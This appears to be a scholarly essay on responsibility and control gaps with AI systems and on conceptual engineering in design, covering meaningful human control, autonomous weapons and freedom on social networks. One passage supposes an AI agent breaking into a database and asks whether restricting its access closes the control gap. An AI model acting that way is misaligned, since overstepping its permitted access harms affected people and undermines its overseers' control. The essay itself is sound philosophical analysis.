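The most ambitious approach is to make the artificial agent a moral agent. List proposes permitting powerful organisations to operate in high-stakes settings only if they are fit to be held responsible for what they do. He proposes a similar rule for machines, but allows their legal representatives to bear the responsibility instead. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks object that a legal representative gives us someone to hold responsible without giving the machine any more control.

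A second way to make an agent safe enough is meaningful human control. It suits machines that still rely on operators, because operators who have it can step in and prevent mistakes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted it to prevent responsibility gaps, whereas Veluwenkamp and Hindriks treat it as one of several ways to achieve safety. They also extend it to organisations. If a company's roles fit together badly, a warning from one department may never reach the person who could act on it.

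Safety engineering takes the opposite approach and reduces the risk. Some barriers prevent accidents, such as software that caps how much money a trader can risk, or a sensor that checks for helmets at the entrance to a building site. Others limit the damage afterwards, such as a backup generator that keeps a system running during a power cut. Social control changes the circumstances in which the agent operates, for example through a law that keeps drones away from built-up areas.

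A machine with no sensitivity to moral reasons can therefore be free of control gaps if people restrict it well enough. This result suits a warehouse robot, which can be kept at a safe distance from people. It is less satisfactory for a system that decides who gets a benefit, because that system can't do its job without affecting people's claims.

In 2024, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks wrote that fully autonomous machines that operate effectively across many areas were "rare if not non-existent". By late 2026, AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

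Veluwenkamp and Hindriks did not write about such agents, but one can extend their account to them. If an agent broke into a database, the main issue would be whether the risk of a break-in was acceptable given the safeguards in place, which does not depend on how much harm the break-in did. Limiting an agent's access to the internet could close a control gap without making the agent any better at recognising reasons.

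*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) presents AI agents as a case of the responsibility gap. It is hard to blame one individual for what an agent does because users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over it. Its behaviour can depend on several sets of instructions, on its tools and on other agents. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could reply that people can be at fault without complete control, as the drunk driver is. But it is harder to say who counts as an operator. Someone who types an instruction and goes to lunch contributes directly to what the agent does, as an operator would, but she isn't there to stop it.

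### Objections about wrongdoing and victims

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, object that a low level of risk cannot turn a wrong into an accident. They imagine an employee who makes far fewer mistakes than average. If she wrongs someone, she is still fully responsible despite her good record.

In response to a later version of the paper, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say they never claimed that a machine is acceptable once it makes fewer mistakes than people, because the standard for machines may be higher. That corrects a misunderstanding, but the employee example would work against any standard, however high. A better reply would be that the employee is a moral agent and the machine is not, so we can learn little from her wrongdoing about whether a machine's mistake calls for blame.

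The objection is stronger if we apply it to an engineer. Suppose she knows of a cheap repair for a defect but skips it because the car is already safer than the standard requires. If the defect then causes a death, she seems blameworthy. A risk-based account can allow for this only if the acceptable level of risk depends partly on how easily someone could have reduced it.

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke would hold the user responsible. They argue that only those who can respect other people's rights, and answer for violating them, may act freely in society. A machine can't do this, so it may act only on a freedom that its user lends it, and the user answers for the result. They expect this to indirectly push companies to make safer machines. The proposal makes clear who is responsible after every accident, but it is hard on a car owner who could neither discover a hidden defect nor repair it.

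Victims may have a complaint even when nobody is to blame. *Reactive attitudes* are responses such as resentment, which we keep or give up as we learn more about why someone acted as they did. According to *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* (2024), adjusting these attitudes is an important part of how people make sense of harm they have suffered, and AI agents can disrupt this process. A victim may then suffer a second harm, called hermeneutic harm, because she cannot make sense of what happened to her. This can occur whether or not responsibility gaps are real. Closing control gaps would make such cases rarer but would not help the victim of an accident that fell within the acceptable risk.

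In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Santoni de Sio and Mecacci defend the idea of a responsibility gap, but they think there are four and that designing for meaningful human control can address them. The incoherence argument concerns only blame, so it does not show, for instance, that some official will always be able to explain a decision to the public.

In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) call the control and knowledge conditions a red herring, because evidence from cognitive science shows that individual humans have very similar trouble meeting them. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks can accept much of this, since they also find control gaps in humans. But if people often have less control than we suppose, it is harder to use the sober driver as an example of someone with enough control.

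### Two concepts in place of one

In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) examines how philosophers have defined responsibility gaps and concludes that the concept is defective. He proposes splitting it into two more precise concepts: *epistemic responsibility gaps*, where it is difficult to identify who is to blame, and *control misalignments*, where control is not distributed as it should be.

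Suppose someone at a software supplier carelessly changes a setting in a hospital's infusion pump, and a patient receives the wrong dose. Five people had access, and the supplier kept no record of who made the change. This is an epistemic responsibility gap, in which someone is to blame but nobody else knows who. Better records would close the gap but would not make the pump safer.

Control misalignments seem to differ from control gaps in that a gap is a shortfall in one agent's control, whereas a misalignment depends on who has control and who ought to have it. The smart traffic lights in Veluwenkamp's project on democratic control could be perfectly safe and still let the supplier decide whether cyclists go first, when the city council should decide. That would be a misalignment without a control gap. The drunk driver case is a control gap without a misalignment, because the right person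 is at the wheel but is not fit to drive.

Splitting the concept is compatible with calling it incoherent. If the usual concept contains a contradiction, that is a good reason to replace it, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks limited their argument in a footnote to gaps understood as shortfalls in responsibility, accepting that there are other useful conceptions. But in 2024 they proposed that we would be better off without the notion, and they set aside opaque algorithms and complicated organisations as mere obstacles to finding out who is to blame. In 2025 Veluwenkamp instead made the difficulty of finding out who is to blame one of the two things that the revised concept should capture.

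The new name may cause confusion, because an epistemic responsibility gap is a lack of knowledge, not of responsibility. Investigators also cannot always tell at the start whether they face such a gap. If they have found nobody to blame for a crash, they may have overlooked someone, or nobody may be to blame.

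## Choosing the concepts that engineers design for

Veluwenkamp's proposal to split the concept of a responsibility gap applied a method that he and several colleagues at Delft had begun to develop around the end of 2020. The method starts from the observation that new technology can make it unclear whether a moral concept applies. Mechanical ventilators, for example, left doctors unsure whether a patient with a beating heart but no brain activity was dead. It is also unclear whether two people trust each other if a blockchain guarantees that both will keep their contract. In *Technology as Driver for Morally Motivated Conceptual Engineering* (2022), Veluwenkamp, Capasso and colleagues argue that philosophers of technology already revise concepts in response to such problems, usually without saying so.

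They distinguish a concept from its conceptions, which are more precise ways of spelling it out. Two people can share the concept of justice and still disagree about which principles make a society just. They take conceptual engineering to be the search for the best conception of a concept in a particular context. It is needed when the conception people use conflicts with their moral judgements.

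### Control, critical thinking and freedom

Engineers usually say that someone controls a system if she can physically intervene in it. That standard implies that a driver who has switched on adaptive cruise control controls the car, even if she does not know when to intervene. It also implies that nobody controls a fully autonomous car, so nobody seems to be responsible for what it does. Veluwenkamp and colleagues think that meaningful human control gives better results in both cases. They add that a system that meets the tracking condition always acts in line with a specific person's reasons. This claim is stronger than Veluwenkamp's own paper of the same year supports, because he argued there that the relevant reasons may be the same for everyone.

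Lavinia Marin wrote the case study on critical thinking. After the Second World War, educators hoped that citizens who could recognise propaganda would resist dictators, and they thought of critical thinking as a set of individual skills and virtues. Applied to social media, this conception implies that users who spread misinformation are to blame. But the platforms keep showing people what they already believe, and it is hard to tell which posts deserve scrutiny. Marin therefore proposes a conception that covers the thinker together with her environment. Designers could improve that environment by slowing users down or showing them more varied sources.

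Her criticism of the platforms is plausible, but it doesn't obviously require a new conception of critical thinking. We can blame a platform for making critical thinking harder and still regard critical thinking as something individuals do, just as we can say that a storm makes sailing harder without treating the weather as part of the sailor's skill.

Marianna Capasso and Jonne Maas wrote the case study on freedom. Many liberals hold that a person is free to the extent that others do not interfere with her choices. People objected when Cambridge Analytica used the data of millions of Facebook users for political profiling, even though this did not obviously remove any of the users' options. Francis Fukuyama and his co-authors compare the power of such companies to a loaded gun on a table, which may be dangerous to leave there even if nobody picks it up. Capasso and Maas think freedom as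 non-domination explains this worry better than non-interference does. On this conception, which Philip Pettit and Quentin Skinner defend, a person is unfree if someone has unaccountable power to interfere with her, whether or not he uses it.

Veluwenkamp and colleagues want philosophers to be explicit about four choices in this kind of work:

- **What makes a conception best:** It might fit the structure of reality, or it might serve the purpose for which we need the concept. The case studies favour the second answer. A driver can have causal control and lack meaningful human control, and since both descriptions are true, the facts do not tell us which one to use.
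- **Whether the topic has changed:** Critics say that meaningful human control is no longer about control. The reply is that both conceptions are meant to help us decide who is responsible, and that a shared role can be enough to keep the topic the same.
- **How widely the revision applies:** Meaningful human control refers to a system's design history, so it is no use for asking whether someone controls her own arm. Non-domination might be the right conception of freedom everywhere, but one can adopt it for social media without believing that.
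- **Whether to invent or borrow:** Non-domination comes from debates about the state and its citizens. Meaningful human control is an adaptation of Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control.

Moral judgements help to select the conception, so the conception cannot provide much independent support for them. Someone who thinks that Facebook's users were perfectly free will see no conflict, and so no reason to adopt non-domination. The method is more useful to people who already share the judgement and want to know what to build.

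Hopster and Löhr argue in *Conceptual Engineering and Philosophy of Technology* that philosophers often revise concepts to adapt them to new circumstances, without aiming to improve them. Control fits this description well. The engineers' old conception need not have been bad, since it works for a bicycle.

### From values to technical requirements

Design for Values is a method for building moral values into technology. Researchers at Delft helped develop it, influenced by Value Sensitive Design, which Batya Friedman and others began in computer science in the early 1990s. Its main tool is the value hierarchy. A designer puts a value at the top, translates it into norms for the context, and then translates those norms into technical requirements.

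Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven (2023), in *Design for values and conceptual engineering*, point out that design requirements depend on which conception of a value the designer has in mind. A designer who wants a social media platform to be democratic will need a secure voting system if she thinks democracy is mainly about voting. If she thinks it is mainly about being able to contest decisions, she will need to give users information and ways to protest. They say that Design for Values had no general method for choosing between such conceptions, and that its practitioners tended to overlook the option of creating new ones.

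Their main example is autonomous weapons. The value is responsibility, and the norm is that someone must have control over what the weapon does. They express each conception of control as a pair of inferences, in which "X → Y" means that anyone who says X ought to accept Y. They attribute the first conception to Sparrow, who argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what such weapons do:

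**Operational control**

- A is responsible for outcome O → A controls O
- A controls O → A can, or could, causally influence O

Johannes Himmelreich keeps the first inference but replaces the second:

**Robust tracking control**

- A is responsible for outcome O → A controls O
- A controls O → O tracks A's decisions

An outcome tracks a commander's decisions if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations and it would not occur in those situations without that order. Designing for operational control seems to require that a human be able to intervene in an attack, while designing for robust tracking control seems to require that the weapon reliably carry out its orders and not attack without them.

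A remotely piloted drone could meet both requirements, but the requirements conflict when nobody can reach the weapon after launch. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven conclude that nobody could be responsible for what such a weapon does under Sparrow's conception, but somebody could be under Himmelreich's, provided engineers make the weapon reliable enough.

But the inferences attributed to Sparrow are too weak to support his conclusion. An officer who launches a weapon causally influences the outcome, because the weapon would have attacked nobody if she had not launched it. To rule out her responsibility, the second inference would have to require direct influence during the attack. Also, both conceptions give only necessary conditions for responsibility. A weapon that follows orders perfectly makes it possible to hold the officer responsible, but she may still have an excuse, for instance if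 her superiors lied to her about the target.

### How to choose a conception

Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven choose between conceptions using Amie Thomasson's pragmatic approach, on which the best conception is the one that best serves the concept's function. A concept's function, in their sense, is roughly what the concept allows us to do. The function of marriage, for example, is plausibly to give a special legal and social status to a range of close relationships, so a conception that includes same-sex couples serves it better than one that excludes them.

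In the discovery phase, the designer finds out what function the concept has now. One way is to start from a typical case and show that other cases derive from it. Miranda Fricker does this for blame, starting with someone who tells a wrongdoer, with feeling, that he is at fault. She concludes that the point of blame is to make the wrongdoer see what he did partly from the victim's point of view, and then explains self-blame and blame by third parties as variations on this case. Another way is to trace the concept's history, which is harder but may be necessary if there is no typical case or if the concept met a need that people no longer have.

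In the next phase, the justificatory one, the designer asks whether the concept ought to have this function. Sally Haslanger argues that existing concepts of race and gender help legitimise discrimination, and proposes replacements that would help people fight injustice. Sometimes it may be right to drop the concept altogether. Elizabeth Anscombe thought we should drop the moral "ought", which she believed had made sense only as part of a belief in divine law.

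If the concept is worth keeping, the designer can use the constructive phase to *conserve* a conception already in use, *create* a new one, or *convert* one from another context. People can easily mistake creation for conversion. For example, "digital trust" sounds familiar because it combines two familiar words, but somebody still has to decide what follows from saying that a system has it.

### Freedom on a social network

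Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven apply the method to a non-profit organisation that wants to build an alternative to Facebook or Twitter. Its stakeholders say the network should not limit users' freedom. If freedom means the absence of external obstacles, the network should interfere with users as little as possible, but if it means self-determination, the network should help them achieve their own goals.

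Veluwenkamp and his co-author skip the discovery phase and assume that we call someone free to indicate that she stands in a desirable relation to the powerful. They describe this account as plausible but simplistic, and think it is probably what the stakeholders meant. They argue that neither of the two familiar conceptions serves this function well. Social media companies arguably interfere much less than they could, but users are still at their mercy. A slave whose master leaves him alone is in a similar position, because the master can change his mind at any time. So they adapt the republican conception of freedom as non-domination to this context. They suggest decentralisation as a design norm and blockchain as one possible requirement.

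Much of this result depends on the function assumed for the concept of freedom. If we call people free to describe how they stand to the powerful, then a conception that concerns power has a large advantage from the start. The 2022 paper had already given freedom the same function, but after arguing for non-domination and without deriving the function independently.

Suppose instead that we call people free mainly to indicate what they are able to do. Imagine two networks whose owners can delete any post without explanation. One owner deletes a thousand critical posts a day and the other has never deleted any. Users of both networks are dominated, so non-domination alone doesn't distinguish between them. A dissident deciding where to publish would want a conception of freedom that does, such as non-interference.

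Fricker's method might not settle the matter either, because the result could depend on which case is treated as typical. Someone who starts with the slave of a lenient master will probably arrive at non-domination, while someone who starts with a prisoner in a locked cell may arrive at non-interference. A better test would be to ask the stakeholders. If they object to the owner who has never deleted a post, this is evidence they care about power as well as interference.

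Even with the assumption, one still needs to argue that it is bad to be at a company's mercy when the company behaves well, and the comparison with slavery supports this. The step from non-domination to blockchain is weaker, because republicans object to unaccountable power, which an independent appeals body could also reduce. A decentralised network can also leave users at the mercy of whoever runs the few largest servers.

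### Which functions matter

The method therefore needs a way to decide which of a concept's possible functions should guide the design. In *Conceptual Engineering*, published in the journal *Mind*, Köhler and Veluwenkamp (2024) argue that it should be a normative function. A concept has such a function if using it has some effect, in a relevant range of circumstances, that gives people a normative reason to have the concept. The reason can be moral, or it can be that the concept helps us understand something or live better.

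Other philosophers take a concept's function to be the effect that explains why people keep using it. But if a concept of race has survived because it helps to justify discrimination, that is no reason to design one that justifies it more effectively.

Matthieu Queloz offers a more plausible alternative. He argues that people should let a newly engineered concept guide their thinking because it serves concerns they already have and would endorse on reflection. Köhler and Veluwenkamp object that people's concerns may be bad, even after reflection. Suppose a community has decisive reasons to extend the concept of marriage to same-sex couples, but some members have no concern that this would serve. Köhler and Veluwenkamp think the community should still make the change. The disagreement resembles the one about tracking, where Veluwenkamp argued that a system should follow the reasons people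 have and not their actual motives.

If a concept has several normative functions, the one supported by the strongest reasons should guide the work. Köhler and Veluwenkamp compare this to designing a kitchen knife. Its main function is to cut food, which is a reason to make it sharp, but the designer must also consider safety and avoid toxic materials. A knife for filleting fish should be sharper than one for children, and people may likewise need different versions of a concept in different contexts.

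They also use normative functions to answer the charge that conceptual engineers change the subject. A philosopher might redefine free will so that it no longer conflicts with determinism, but this helps only if the new concept preserves what made people care about free will. If it does, they think it hardly matters whether the topic is exactly the same. That seems right for some purposes, but two things can share a function without being substitutes for each other. Control over a car and compulsory insurance can both help victims get compensation, but telling a passenger that the car is insured doesn't answer the question of whether anyone controls it.

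On this account, the designers of the social network would need to show that people have stronger reasons to want a concept that describes their relation to the powerful than one that describes their options. The account does not make this easier to show, since people with different political views will weigh the reasons differently. Köhler and Veluwenkamp rely on ordinary moral argument to settle such questions. They accept that a community whose members disagree may need fair procedures for deciding which concepts to introduce, but leave the details to future work.

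### Getting a concept adopted

Some philosophers, including Herman Cappelen, doubt that anyone can control what words mean. If they are right, even an excellent conception might have no effect. Veluwenkamp responds to this problem in *Impactful Conceptual Engineering* (2025). Van de Poel (2025) reports in *The distinction between generic and specific concepts and why it matters* that Veluwenkamp's solution is to introduce new concepts in specific contexts such as engineering design. A carmaker that wants its cars to be under meaningful human control can write the conditions for such control into its specifications. The cars will then behave differently even if drivers go on using the word "control" as before.

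Veluwenkamp again uses the self-driving car as his example in that paper. Van de Poel quotes him as saying that the functions of control in this context are to reduce the risk we expose others to and to allow us to attribute responsibility appropriately. Veluwenkamp argues that operational control does not serve these functions well enough and recommends meaningful human control instead.

However, a design can serve one function without serving the other. If an engineer fits a car with automatic brakes that the driver cannot override, this may reduce the risk without making it clearer who is responsible for a crash. Detailed records of who changed the software would make responsibility clearer without reducing the risk. A designer with a limited budget has to decide which function matters more, and Veluwenkamp's work with Hindriks on control gaps would support putting risk reduction first.

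Introducing concepts through design also raises a political problem. Queloz and Bieber, in *Conceptual Engineering and the Politics of Implementation*, argue that trying to make new concepts easy to impose goes against the idea of liberal democratic politics. They make an exception for some contexts, such as professions that need to coordinate their concepts. Engineering might qualify, but engineers also make choices for people outside the profession. If a social network adopts one conception of freedom, that choice affects millions of users, most of whom will never see the specification.

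### Concepts that are too general to design

Van de Poel, who works in Veluwenkamp's former department at Delft, thinks that conceptual engineering suits some concepts much better than others. Specific concepts, such as meaningful human control, have a clear function in a particular practice, while generic concepts, such as control, freedom and responsibility, have many functions in many practices. For example, philosophers use the concept of control to decide who is responsible, engineers use it to keep a thermostat working, and citizens use it to evaluate their institutions.

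He gives four reasons why generic concepts are poor candidates for design. They have no clearly defined function against which to judge a proposal. They are too closely connected to other concepts to change in isolation. Their meaning depends on how a whole society uses them, which conceptual engineers cannot control. And people disagree about them for political reasons, so it is unclear who would have the authority to redesign them.

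He illustrates this with the problem of patients on ventilators. A Harvard committee introduced the concept of *brain death* to help decide how doctors should treat these patients and when they could remove organs for transplantation. On van de Poel's interpretation, the committee succeeded because it did not change the general concepts of life and death.

The objection is less damaging to Veluwenkamp than it may seem. Van de Poel counts meaningful human control and freedom as non-domination as specific concepts, so he accepts that philosophers can design them. Veluwenkamp also looks for the best conception in a given context, and the 2022 paper does not claim that non-domination is right in every context. The objection would apply if he tried to replace the general concept of freedom, but he does not need to do that.

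But a specific concept probably can't be isolated as easily as van de Poel suggests. A manufacturer that meets the conditions for meaningful human control may advertise its cars as "under human control", and buyers will probably think that someone can stop the cars. The phrase is attractive partly because of what "control" ordinarily means. Designers who adopt a technical conception therefore need to tell users how it differs from the ordinary one.

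The objection is more serious for a proposal by Himmelreich and Köhler. In *Responsible AI through Conceptual Engineering* (2022), they argue that the dispute about responsibility gaps is partly about what we should mean by "responsibility", and that we should decide this by asking why the concept matters. Köhler and Veluwenkamp similarly suggest in passing that a society with advanced AI might need a concept of responsibility that avoids such gaps. In his 2025 paper on the subject, Veluwenkamp was more cautious and redefined only "responsibility gap", a technical term that few people outside philosophy use.

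Responsibility is one of van de Poel's generic concepts, and its functions can conflict. Suppose a self-driving car kills someone although its manufacturer took every reasonable precaution. If the main function of responsibility is to get compensation for the family, there is a case for a conception on which the manufacturer is responsible. If its main function is the one Fricker finds in blame, which is to get wrongdoers to see the wrong from the point of view of the people they wronged, this conception would work badly, because the manufacturer has done nothing wrong.
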